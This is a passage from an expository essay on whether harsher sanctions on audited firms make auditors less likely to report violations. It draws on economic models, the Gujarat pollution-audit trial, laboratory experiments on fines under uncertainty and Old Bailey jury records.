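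The ceiling rises if a damaging report also drives away other clients. If the auditor lost two more clients of the same size, it would be risking $900,000, and L would have to exceed $9 million. Short and Toffel's findings about lenient monitors fit the formula, because a long relationship or the chance to sell other services raises V, and competition among auditors raises q.

Paying the auditor extra for each report may not solve the problem. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, considered firms that hire outsiders to monitor their employees. Even if the contract rewards the outsider for reporting, the firm can privately arrange for the outsider to monitor less effectively or cover up what it finds. They noted that either the outsider's concern for its reputation or a way of stopping the two from communicating later may prevent this.

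Raising L may fail to deter violations when the auditor is a partnership and the penalty is closure. The partner who signs a soft report keeps a valued client, while all the partners share the loss if the firm collapses. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) illustrates this with a law firm whose two partners, John and Elizabeth, can each issue an illegal tax opinion. Each would lose 80 if the firm closed, and an illegal opinion leads to closure nine times in ten. If Elizabeth is honest, an opinion that earns John 30 costs him 72 on average, so he refuses. If Elizabeth is going to break the law, the firm will probably close anyway, and John's offence adds only 7.2 to his expected loss, so he gains by issuing the opinion.

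A fine of 80 for each offence, split between the partners, would add 36 to John's expected loss whatever Elizabeth did. Hamdani and Klement calculated that when neither partner knows how tempted the other is, closure deters only offences worth less than about 20 to the offender, while the fine deters those worth up to 36. Partners in an audit firm may therefore be less honest if a regulator threatens to close the firm over a single concealed violation than if it fines the firm for each one.

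### An honest auditor with doubtful evidence

Auditors are often unsure whether they have found a violation. For example, an auditor might think it 70% likely that a factory falsified its emission readings. If the auditor reports the factory and is wrong, the auditor bears a loss c_F, which may include a lawsuit, an angry client and regret at having harmed an innocent firm. If the auditor stays silent and the violation was real, it bears a loss c_M, which may include an auditor sanction and responsibility for the harm that follows.

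If the auditor's confidence is p, reporting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_F, and silence has an expected cost of p × c_M. The auditor therefore reports if

p > c_F / (c_F + c_M).

When both costs are 1, the auditor reports if it is more than 50% sure. If c_F rises to 4 and c_M stays at 1, it reports only if it is more than 80% sure. If both are 4, the threshold is 50% again, because only the ratio of the two costs matters. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2020) applies similar reasoning to criminal trials, defining reasonable doubt as the standard of proof that minimises the expected social cost of false convictions and false acquittals.

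If a legislature triples the fine for an existing offence, wrongly accusing a client becomes much worse, but missing a violation does no more harm than before. Unless the sanction on auditors rises too, they will demand stronger evidence. A heavy fine for a violation that could kill people may not have this effect, because missing that violation is also much worse.

The threshold affects how many violations the authority hears about. Suppose an auditor's confidence in its suspicions is spread evenly from 0 to 100% and is accurate, so that 70% of the suspicions it holds with 70% confidence are real. With a threshold of 50%, it reports 75% of real violations, and 25% of its reports are wrong. Raising the threshold to 80% reduces these figures to 36% and 10%.

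Whether this makes a harsher fine backfire depends on how quickly c_F grows. The next table keeps c_M at 1 and sets c_F at 1 for a $1 million fine. In one case, c_F grows in proportion to the fine. In the other, it grows with the square of the fine, as it might for an auditor who minds ruining an innocent firm far more than costing it a modest sum.

| Client sanction | Violations reported if c_F grows in proportion | Expected penalty | Violations reported if c_F grows with the square | Expected penalty |
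|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 75% | $0.75 million | 75% | $0.75 million |
| $2 million | 56% | $1.11 million | 36% | $0.72 million |
| $4 million | 36% | $1.44 million | 11% | $0.46 million |

In the proportional case, quadrupling the fine cuts reporting by about half but nearly doubles the expected penalty. The authority gets less information, but deterrence does not weaken. If c_F grows with the square of the fine, both reporting and the expected penalty fall.

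A cautious auditor also accuses fewer innocent clients, which makes compliance more worthwhile. In the squared case, an innocent client under suspicion faces an expected penalty of $0.25 million when the fine is $1 million, but only $0.08 million when it is $2 million. The gap between violators' and innocent clients' expected penalties therefore widens from $0.50 million to $0.64 million, even though violators' expected penalty falls slightly. At a fine of $4 million, the gap narrows to $0.44 million.

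### Andreoni on reasonable doubt

Andreoni's 1991 model, explained in the university lecture notes on the economics of crime titled *Criminal procedure*, applies the same comparison to a judge or juror. The harm from convicting an innocent person includes the punishment, so it rises with the penalty, while the harm from acquitting a guilty person depends on how serious the crime was and not necessarily on the penalty. A heavier penalty for the same crime therefore raises the level of proof the judge requires. If the strength of the evidence is spread evenly between zero and one across cases, the chance of conviction is one minus this threshold. Multiplying that by the chance of arrest gives the chance of punishment.

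Each offender also has a minimum chance of punishment that will deter them, and it falls as the penalty grows. A heavier penalty encourages crime if it reduces the actual chance of punishment by a larger percentage than it reduces this minimum. For a risk-neutral offender, this happens when the heavier penalty lowers the expected penalty.

*Criminal procedure* also shows that raising penalties eventually becomes counterproductive if judges are more risk-averse than offenders, which is plausible. The result does not establish that any existing penalty has passed that point. The effect should be weaker for fines than for prison. Researchers have since tested the juror's side of the model in the laboratory.

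Andreoni concluded that the best fine rises with the severity of the offence, whereas Becker's argument favoured the largest possible fine for every offence. The threshold formula helps to explain Andreoni's result. For a grave offence, c_M is high, so a court can impose a heavy penalty without requiring near-certainty of guilt. The same penalty for a trivial offence would make the court reluctant to convict.

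Unlike a juror, an auditor may depend on the accused for its income, which gives it another reason to want strong evidence. But an authority can check an auditor's report before imposing a penalty. If the authority is likely to catch a mistaken report, c_F is low, and the auditor can pass on suspicions it would otherwise keep to itself. The auditor loses this protection if a finding automatically triggers a sanction.

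The authority could also match the size of the sanction to the strength of the evidence, as Lando proposed in 2005 for criminal sentences. *Criminal procedure* gives an example in which prosecutors charge half of all offenders, with evidence that is 99% reliable in half of those cases and 90% reliable in the other half. If everyone convicted gets four years, an offender's expected sentence is 1.89 years. Giving five years in the strong cases and three in the weak ones raises it to 1.91 years, because the longer sentences fall more often on guilty people. The gain in deterrence is small. For auditors, the main benefit would be a lower c_F in doubtful cases, which they are most tempted to leave out.

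### Clients that hide violations

In the models so far, the client's only response to a harsher sanction has been to dismiss the auditor. But it can also spend money on preventing or hiding violations. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2016) studies this choice in supply chains where a well-known brand audits the factories that make its goods. It identifies a "backfiring condition" under which more auditing, or publicity for bad audit results, leads the supplier to put more effort into hiding information and less into preventing harm. Penalising the supplier for causing harm or for trying to deceive the auditor may backfire in the same way.

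A simplified version shows why. Suppose hiding succeeds with probability h, and a supplier caught with a violation loses S. Preventing a violation then saves the supplier (1 − h) × S on average. If the buyer doubles S, the supplier has more reason to take care, but also more reason to hide. If hiding already succeeds 90% of the time, raising that to 95% halves the supplier's chance of being caught and cancels out the doubled penalty. Any further improvement in hiding makes care less worthwhile than it was before the penalty doubled. If hiding succeeds only 10% of the time, an improvement of five percentage points lowers the chance of being caught only from 90% to 85%.

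This matches Plambeck and Taylor's finding that backfiring occurs whenever the supplier is likely to hide information successfully. The exact condition depends on how quickly hiding becomes more expensive as the supplier does more of it. They thought the condition was common or becoming more common, but their evidence was anecdotal.

They also found that, under the backfiring condition, a buyer can get a supplier to take more care by reducing the supplier's profit margin, either by paying less for the goods or by requiring higher wages. This is probably because the supplier has less to gain from lying to keep a less profitable contract. The same reasoning applies to suppliers that subcontract work without permission, because the buyer's auditor never visits the subcontractor's factory.

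The brand in this model commissions the audit for its own purposes, whereas a regulated firm usually pays for its own audit and faces a penalty from the state. In both cases, the audited firm faces a similar choice between preventing a violation and hiding it. A regulator considering a heavier fine should therefore first ask how often firms already deceive their auditors.

### Firms that would rather not know

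A firm can choose not to collect evidence of violations, so that it has none to hide. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, studied firms that are liable for their employees' offences however hard they try to prevent them. Monitoring employees reduces the firm's expected liability by deterring some offences, but increases it by making the authorities more likely to learn about the rest. If the second effect is stronger, a larger fine gives the firm even less reason to monitor.

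In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees break the law if the firm does not monitor them, and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If the firm monitors them, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines. The firm will therefore not monitor, however large the fine is.

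The result reverses in another of their examples, where monitoring reduces the number of offences from five to two and raises the chance of detection to one in three. The firm's expected liability falls from one fine to two-thirds of a fine, so monitoring pays if the fine is more than three times the cost of monitoring. A larger fine strengthens the incentive to monitor only if monitoring reduces the number of offences by a larger factor than it raises the chance of detection.

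A firm's own records can be used as evidence against it. Arlen and Kraakman cited Princeton Newport, an investment firm whose trading records led the government to suspect an employee of illegal trading. The government later found evidence against the firm itself in its documents and in recordings of its traders' telephone calls. A compulsory audit stops a firm from refusing all scrutiny, but the auditor still depends heavily on records that the firm chose to create. If the firm stops recording calls or testing its products, the auditor has less to find.

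Closure can weaken the incentive to monitor in another way. Hamdani and Klement described a firm with assets of 100 and two employees who will each commit fraud if nobody watches them. Moderate monitoring prevents each fraud 20% of the time, and extensive monitoring prevents it half the time. The government detects every fraud. If any fraud closes the firm, its expected loss is 96 with moderate monitoring and 75 with extensive monitoring, a difference of 21. If the penalty is a fine of 50 for each fraud, the expected losses are 80 and 50, a difference of 30. If extensive monitoring costs 25 more than moderate monitoring, the firm will pay for it under the fines but not under the threat of closure. This argument for graduated sanctions does not assume that anyone is corrupt.

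Arlen and Kraakman's remedy was to make the sanction depend on the firm's behaviour. If a firm pays a fine of twice the cost of monitoring only when it has failed to monitor, it will monitor. They preferred a mixed system with high penalties, large reductions for firms that monitor, investigate and report, and substantial liability even for firms that do everything required. The remaining liability gives firms a reason to prevent offences in ways that no court could specify. This system depends on courts being able to judge whether monitoring was adequate, and uncertainty about the standard can lead firms to do too much or too little.

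### Discounts for confessing

A heavy sanction can also lead a violator to report itself. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed that a violator will confess if the reduced sanction for confessing is no larger than the full sanction multiplied by the chance of detection. If the full sanction is $1 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the violator will confess when the reduced sanction is $100,000 or less. Raising the full sanction to $3 million raises that limit to $300,000.

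Letting violators who confess pay a lower sanction need not weaken deterrence, because a violator who pays $100,000 for certain is no better off on average than one who takes a 10% risk of paying $1 million. The authority also saves money, because it doesn't have to investigate people who have confessed. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the best sanction for violators who don't confess is the largest they can pay.

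This incentive depends on the chance of detection, which may itself depend on a paid auditor, so clients can have less reason to report themselves when auditors report less. In the earlier example, tripling a $1 million fine made auditors report so much less that the expected penalty fell from $0.6 million to $0.45 million. A client offered a reduced fine of $500,000 for confessing would confess before the increase but not after it.

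Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide (2023), in *Corporate criminals in a market context*, reached a similar conclusion about the authorities' own investigations. In their model, more cases come to light through confessions when the authorities put more effort into independent detection. Authorities that rely too heavily on confessions invest too little in detection, which gives firms less reason to look for offences and admit them.

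When several people know about a violation, the law can set them against one another. *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Angelucci and Han, 2015) found that the authority can increase deterrence without more audits by offering employees who confess a smaller sanction than they would expect if they stayed silent. An employer that tolerates misconduct and wants to keep it quiet must then promise to compensate its employees if they are convicted, which makes tolerating misconduct more expensive. If employees are indifferent to risk, the best sanction for those who confess is zero.

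When the employer reports the employee, however, Angelucci and Han advise the authority to reduce the employer's sanction only partially and punish the employee in full. They contrasted this with practice in the United States and Europe, where leniency for a company often protects the employees who took part.

A serious objection to leniency is that it may encourage misconduct. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, modelled a corporation that profits from breaking the law even after fines and pays its manager in ways that encourage such misconduct. A deep discount for confessing or for running a compliance programme makes misconduct cheaper. The corporation may then commit more of it before confessing, so total harm increases even if each episode ends sooner.

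The two models differ mainly in how large the discount is and whether penalties were adequate to begin with. Kaplow and Shavell set the reduced sanction equal to the expected penalty for silence, so confessing saves a violator nothing on average. If the expected penalty is $100,000 and the authority instead accepts $20,000 from anyone who confesses, breaking the law costs a fifth as much. Some discounts are larger still. In May 2025, the head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division said it would guarantee not to charge companies that voluntarily report their own misconduct, cooperate fully and put things right.

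### The case for severe sanctions

An authority can raise the auditor's own losses from silence along with the client sanction, though several of these arguments assume that those losses stay the same. Suppose it fines an auditor caught concealing a violation twice the client sanction, and the chance of exposure is 10%. Using the earlier dismissal figures and leaving reputation aside, an auditor that finds a violation with a $100,000 sanction expects to lose $60,000 in profit by reporting and $20,000 by staying silent, so it stays silent. With a $1 million sanction, it expects to lose $180,000 by reporting and $200,000 by staying silent, so it reports. With a $3 million sanction, the expected losses are $270,000 and $600,000. Here a harsher sanction makes the auditor more willing to report, because its own penalty keeps growing while the fees at stake do not.

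The same rule would fail against bribery, since deterring it required a penalty nine times the client's sanction at this chance of exposure. It would also fail if the auditor could not afford the fine. But auditors who care about their reputation have more to lose than the fine, especially if a concealed violation injures people. Serious violations may also be harder to hide, since an explosion or an outbreak of illness would bring investigators when a paperwork violation would not.

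A grave consequence can also make an auditor investigate further. Suppose an auditor is 50% sure of a violation and could settle the question with a test that costs 1. If c_F and c_M are both 1, guessing has an expected cost of 0.5, so the test is not worth doing. If both are 10, guessing has an expected cost of 5, so the auditor does the test and reports the violation if it is real. If only c_F rises to 10, staying silent still has an expected cost of 0.5, so the auditor has no reason to do the test. In this example, a higher c_F encourages investigation only if c_M rises too.

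The authority also has more reason to check. *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen, 1995) models a court that can reduce its errors by taking more care. In this model, as the harm from an offence increases, the best penalty and the best level of care sometimes both jump at a certain point instead of rising smoothly. This suggests that some violations may justify severe penalties only if the authority also checks thoroughly.

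More checking can outweigh the auditor's fear of losing a client. If backchecks raise the chance of exposure from 10% to 25%, the auditor that would lose $2 million if exposed faces an expected cost of silence of $500,000, up from $200,000. Reporting would cost it only $300,000, even if the report closed the client. With these figures, the authority could impose the harshest client sanction and still receive the report.

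Severe penalties also make discounts valuable. A firm has little reason to monitor its employees or confess just to reduce a trivial fine, so Arlen and Kraakman combined large reductions with high penalties. Hamdani and Klement acknowledged that the threat of closure can be a powerful deterrent when the chance of conviction is low, and that it may even lead some firms to monitor too much. In their example of the two partners, the threat began to deter less only when conviction became likely.

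The case for severe sanctions is weakest on timing. A client can dismiss an auditor within weeks of a damaging report, while exposure may take years or never happen. An auditor that cares more about this year's income than about a distant lawsuit will give the consequences of silence less weight than the formula does.

### When the effect changes direction

For each of these mechanisms, the outcome depends on which of two quantities grows faster as the client sanction rises.

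| Decision | A harsher client sanction helps if | It backfires if |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor weighs its fees against exposure | The penalty for silence or the chance of exposure rises enough to exceed the fees at risk | Dismissal becomes more likely and the expected cost of silence stays below the fees at risk |
| Auditor weighs doubtful evidence | Missing a violation becomes worse by a larger factor than a wrong accusation does | Wrong accusations become so much worse that reports fall by a larger factor than the sanction rises |
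| Client chooses between care and hiding | Hiding is difficult, so its success rate barely changes | The chance that hiding fails falls by a larger factor than the sanction rises |
| Client decides whether to monitor itself | Monitoring prevents more liability than it reveals, or earns a large enough reduction in the sanction | Monitoring reveals more liability than it prevents, and the firm gets no credit for it |
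| Client decides whether to confess | The chance of detection holds up, and the discount does not make violations cheap | Auditors report so much less that the expected penalty drops below the price of confessing |

A sanction may also backfire through a combination of effects that would each be harmless alone. Suppose an auditor is 70% sure it has found a violation and reports when it is at least 50% sure. Doubling the fine might raise that threshold to 67%, and the auditor would still report. But the client might also respond to the higher fine by hiding its records better, reducing the auditor's confidence to 60%. That is above the old threshold but below the new one, so the auditor does not report.

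## Experiments that changed auditors' incentives

The models assume that auditors respond to bribes, dismissal and the risk of exposure. Measuring how strongly they respond requires two readings of the same violation, one from the auditor and one from someone with no reason to misreport it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) collected both in a trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

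### The audit market in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, concerned that inspections were failing, ordered each plant with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm it hires and pays. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and send their report to the plant and the board.

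The scheme's written rules were strict for both plants and auditors. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity, and one whose audit reported violations could be fined or closed. Auditors had to requalify every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor whose reports proved inaccurate.

Audit prices suggest that many auditors never did the required work. Plants in the ordinary market paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, and some people in the trade told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Proper sampling and laboratory tests cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial. The board distrusted the reports and reviewed them only cursorily. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board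 ignored them, and lost.

### Four changes in one package

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 in the ordinary market. Under the new rules, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from the central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.

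Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced return visits to check 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same spot, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the first year, auditors faced no specific consequences for inaccurate readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

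Even with a 20% backcheck rate, an auditor who lies habitually is likely to have a false report backchecked. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who falsifies reports from five visits has a 67% chance of a backcheck on at least one of them.

The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. Duflo and colleagues argued that the changes would work poorly on their own. Without backchecks, auditors could take higher pay without doing better audits, and backchecks would do little if plants could still hire auditors known to be lenient.

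### What the auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also ran backchecks at plants in the ordinary market, without warning the auditors there. The comparison covers eight pollutants:

| Market | Readings within the legal limit, per auditors | Readings within the limit, per backchecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

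The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the ordinary market, false reporting was clearest for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while backchecks found 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where backchecks found only 19%. They also reported some very clean plants as being in that range, which didn't help the clients and suggests that auditors were writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

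Some false reporting survived the reform. Auditors still placed 39% of the reformed plants in the suspicious band, against 14% in the backchecks.

Some audit firms, 15 of them in the second year, worked in both markets at once, which helps separate a change in auditors' behaviour from the effect of better auditors joining the scheme. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new rules, and the pollution they reported was 0.13 standard deviations higher. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that difference is about 27 milligrams per litre, close to the legal limit of 30.

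Paying auditors for accuracy seems to have had a separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling gradually, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the new pay scale began. It did not jump in the ordinary market. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump, but it is hard to find another explanation.

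### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in wastewater, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary market account for part of the gap. Capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

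The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only three points or less. Only the dirtiest fifth or so of plants had cleaned up, and Duflo and colleagues traced this to the way the board punishes. They matched three years of the board's inspections with the actions that followed. The board could send a letter, issue a citation that required a reply, warn of closure or order the utility to cut off the plant's power. Closure warnings and power cuts made up less than 10% of its actions against plants polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, and more than 70% against those polluting at more than ten times the limit. The threat of disconnection was real, since about one plant in ten had lost a utility connection in the year before the trial.

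A plant at ten times the limit therefore had far more to fear from an honest auditor than a plant just over it. By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and had benefits of about $7,300, mostly at heavy polluters.

### Penalties that stayed the same

Both groups of plants faced the same penalties throughout, so the trial cannot show whether auditors would have reported more violations under lighter fines or fewer under heavier ones. It does provide evidence about some possible reasons auditors left violations unreported.

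Auditors in the ordinary market hid most violations, including many that would probably have brought the client no more than a letter or a citation. Low audit fees and the client's freedom to choose its auditor explain this better than fear of closing the client's plant, which cannot explain why auditors hid minor violations. The low fees and the freedom to choose would remain even if the legislature halved every fine.

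The result also fits poorly with models in which a client can freely buy silence. Under the accuracy scheme, the worst auditors earned 17,500 rupees (about $350) less per audit than the best, and ran some risk that the board would strike them off. A plant facing a power cut would surely have paid more than that to keep a bad reading out of the report, yet most auditors told the truth. Perhaps plants were reluctant to offer money to auditors they had never met, or two years was too short for such arrangements to form. Some plants may also have expected the board to go on ignoring audits, though the heaviest polluters evidently did not.

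Harsh penalties may still have kept some violations out of the audits. About 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year, and pollution fell less among those that did file. Duflo and colleagues took this as a sign that the dirtiest plants in the ordinary market did not file, which makes sense if only extreme readings bring severe sanctions and the penalty for not filing is less certain.

The trial provides limited evidence about all-or-nothing sanctions because the board applied something close to graduated sanctions in practice, although the law allowed closure for any breach. If the harshest penalty had followed automatically, auditors might have behaved differently, even with a fixed fee and backchecks.

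The board was also an unusually willing partner. It approved the changes under study and had members on the research team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which funds evaluations. An authority that would rather not hear about violations might run the same scheme badly. Duflo and colleagues also warned that the people doing backchecks could start colluding with auditors if the scheme ran longer.

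### Twice as many inspections

Alongside the audit trial, the same researchers doubled how often the board's own inspectors visited one group of plants, choosing the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly.

The board normally chooses which plants to inspect and concentrates on those it expects to be dirty. Half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while those it thought dirtiest might receive ten. The board's severe penalties went to extreme violators, and the random visits found fewer of these than the visits it chose itself, so the extra inspections led to few additional costly penalties. The researchers estimated, using a statistical model fitted to the trial, that inspections the board assigned itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

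The expected penalty rose far less than the number of inspections because the board mostly answered ordinary violations with letters and citations. The researchers also judged that the board had poor information on pollution and estimated that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Reliable audits could help the board decide where to send inspectors, even if no penalty followed directly from the audit report.

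### Punishing under doubt

Authorities are unlikely to let researchers assign heavier fines to some firms at random, but laboratory experimenters can vary fines freely. In *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015) recruited 144 people in Bonn, nearly all students, and paired each potential thief with a judge. Each pair had 2,400 points, worth €4.80, set aside for a children's charity. The potential thief could take the money. The judge saw only whether it was gone and, if so, could impose a fine.

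The fine was either 1,200 or 3,600 points. In some rounds a missing donation proved theft. In others, a donation that nobody had taken still had a 50% chance of disappearing by accident. The judges gained nothing from either decision, and fines went to the charity. Half of the participants in each role simply made a choice, with these results:

| Evidence | Fine (points) | Participants who took the money | Judges who would punish a missing donation |
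|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1,200 | 17% | 86% |
| Certain | 3,600 | 8% | 83% |
| Doubtful | 1,200 | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful | 3,600 | 44% | 31% |

Tripling the fine reduced the share of judges willing to punish by nearly half when the evidence was doubtful, but made almost no difference when it was certain.

By these figures, the expected penalty was also lower under the large fine. A fined thief had to return the 2,400 points as well as pay the fine, so the total loss was 3,600 points under the small fine and 6,000 under the large one. Multiplying these losses by the share of judges who would punish gives an expected loss of about 2,100 points under the small fine and about 1,850 under the large one.

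Theft nevertheless fell from 78% to 44%. One reason may be that people did not foresee how lenient the judges would become. Other participants in the thief's role guessed that five in twelve judges would impose the larger fine, but fewer than four in twelve would have done so. By the participants' estimates, the expected loss rose with the fine.

The other half of the potential thieves said whether they would steal for every possible number of punishing judges. If seven in twelve judges had punished under either fine, tripling the fine would have cut theft from 34% to 12%. With the number who actually punished under each fine, theft fell only from 34% to 27%, a difference of two people, so the judges' leniency cancelled about two-thirds of the extra deterrence.

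The judges' reasons matter for auditors. Feess and colleagues could test Andreoni's argument about the standard of proof because half of the judges stated what they would do for every possible number of thieves in the room. When theft and accident were equally likely explanations, 18 of 34 judges punished with the small fine and 14 of 33 with the large one. Across all possible numbers of thieves, the large fine had a modest but statistically significant effect.

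A second, much larger effect was that fewer people steal under a heavy fine, so a missing donation is more likely to be an accident. The actual theft rates imply that a missing donation was stolen 87% of the time under the small fine and 61% under the large one. The share of judges punishing fell from 79% to 49%. It would have fallen only to 76% if nine people in twelve had stolen under both fines.

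An auditor could reason the same way. One who believes that a very large fine keeps nearly every client honest will tend to read an odd figure in the records as a mistake. If the belief is wrong, violations will go unreported even though the auditor is neither corrupt nor afraid of losing the client. Conclusive evidence removes the problem, which is a reason to pay for better measurement before raising penalties.

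Other experiments only partly support this finding. Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), in an earlier paper with the same main title, also observed less punishment when fines and uncertainty were both high. But they noted that Baumann and Friehe found no difference in punishment between levels of sanction in a similar game. They also described an experiment by Nikiforakis in which players in a group could fine one another. Those players punished far less often once the person they fined could retaliate, as a client can by dismissing its auditor.

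In other experiments, researchers fix the chance of punishment in advance, so no judge can choose to be lenient. Heavier fines then usually deter more. Friesen (2012) also found that raising the fine deterred people from breaking a costly rule more than an equivalent rise in the chance of inspection did. This supports Becker's argument for high fines, but only because the fine in these games cannot change the chance of punishment.

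### Penalties for careless auditors

Unlike these judges, who could lose nothing by letting a thief go, auditors can be penalized for failing to report a violation. Accounting researchers have tested whether the pattern of those penalties matters when the average stays the same. In lawsuits against audit firms, a few very large payouts pull up the average. In a 2008 list of about 80 large payouts over audits, the median was about $38 million, the mean $72 million and the largest $633.5 million.

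In one experiment, participants played auditors who received a report, possibly false, about a number of blue balls. They chose how many balls to sample, and a fixed rule then determined whether the report was accepted. For one group, the penalty for accepting a false report was usually small but occasionally very large. A second group paid a fixed penalty equal to the average of the first group's, and a third group's penalty varied evenly around that average. The first group wrongly accepted 22.3% of reports, the second 10.2% and the third 8.2%.

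A fixed penalty also discouraged the participants who wrote the reports from falsifying them, and the benefit persisted when auditors and report writers played against each other. Participants seem to have given too little weight to rare, large penalties. If working auditors do the same, a legislature that raises the maximum auditor sanction while lawsuits remain rare will get less care from auditors than the average penalty suggests. The accuracy pay in Gujarat instead used small sums and scored every auditor.

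The experiment provides less evidence about concealment. These auditors had no client to please and did not know whether a report was false until they had sampled, so they could fail to look for a violation but not hide one. They earned about $18 for the session.

### Games with a bribe in them

The effect of severity would be easier to measure with an experiment in which a client can pay an auditor to hide a known violation, and the experimenter varies the client's fine while holding the auditor's penalty constant. Existing games have some of these features. Feess and colleagues cited one by Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (2002) in which the risk of a sanction deterred corruption. In *Intrinsic Motivation vs. Corruption*, by Graf Lambsdorff, Grubiak and Werner (2023), one participant played a businessperson who could transfer money to an auditor in the hope of avoiding unfair treatment. The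 payment could be a bribe or a response to extortion. They asked whether corruption or personal motivation has more effect on officials' performance.

*Debarment and Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Robalo, reports the first experiment on excluding colluding bidders from later auctions, a sanction closer to suspension than to a fine. But the bidders colluded with each other, and the experiment had no auditor who could choose whether to expose them.

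In a doctoral thesis on corruption, Spengler (2014) modelled an inspector facing a client and an official who might collude. All three choose their actions partly at random so that the others can't predict them. In that model, heavier penalties on corrupt clients make corruption more likely. A laboratory experiment could test this prediction for a few hundred euros. It would be harder to test whether an auditor would hesitate to put a real client out of business, because no participant in Bonn could cost anyone more than €12.

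## Inspection and court records where penalties differed

Decisions in real courts and inspections can end a life or a business, and legislators sometimes change the penalty without changing the decision-maker's task. Published accounts of more than 200,000 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, give the charge, verdict and sentence over two centuries, during which some penalties changed. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, used these accounts to test whether juries convicted more often when the punishment became milder.

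### Juries and the death penalty

By the early 1800s English law prescribed death for more than 200 offences, including pickpocketing. Parliament then removed the penalty in stages, for fraud in 1813, shoplifting in 1820, forgery and animal theft in 1832, burglary and robbery in 1837, and rape in 1841. In most cases it substituted transportation, which meant shipping the convict to a penal colony for years.

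For each offence, Bindler and Hjalmarsson compared the change in convictions around its reform with the change in the same years for offences whose penalty had not moved. Murder, for example, stayed capital throughout, and manslaughter never was. The comparison removes anything that affected all trials alike, such as the arrival of a professional police force in 1829. It covers about 105,000 trials between 1803 and 1871, and Bindler and Hjalmarsson estimated these effects:

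| Outcome | Change after abolition |
|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | +7.6 points |
| Guilty of the original charge | +15.9 points |
| Guilty only of a lesser charge, among those convicted | −15.3 points |
| Jury recommended mercy, among those convicted | −6.0 points |

The first figure is the least certain. The trials fall into only 25 types of offence, and under a test that allows for this, a rise of that size would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The shift from lesser to original charges passes the same test easily.

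The effect also differed between crimes. In Probable Causation's *Episode 31* (2020), a podcast interview, Hjalmarsson said that abolishing the death penalty raised the chance of conviction by 37% for violent and sex offences and by an insignificant 2% for property crimes. Juries in property cases could avoid a death sentence without acquitting. The law defined many thefts by the value of the goods, so a jury could find that the thief had taken less than, say, five shillings and convict on a lesser charge. After abolition, convictions on the original charge rose by 21% for property crimes and convictions on lesser charges fell. Most violent crimes had no lesser version, so juries that objected to the penalty had to acquit.

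An auditor who grades violations on a scale can move a finding down a step, as the property juries did, and the authority at least learns that something is wrong. If the only choices are a clean report and closure, an auditor who thinks closure is excessive faces the same kind of choice as the juries in violent cases.

Harsh penalties therefore reduced convictions, but the record contains little evidence that they also weakened deterrence. Convictions for violent and sex offences rose 37% after abolition, which means the death penalty had been reducing them by roughly 27%. The expected penalty would have been lower under the old law only if offenders regarded a death sentence as less than 1.37 times as bad as the sentence that replaced it. That is conceivable only because the courts carried out so few executions. Bindler and Hjalmarsson also found no statistically significant change in the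 number of cases reaching court after any of the reforms.

Milder penalties might have made victims more willing to bring strong cases, rather than changing how juries decided. Bindler and Hjalmarsson searched the trial accounts for words such as "evidence", "police" and "witness", and found no increase after abolition that would suggest stronger cases, though word counts are a crude measure of proof.

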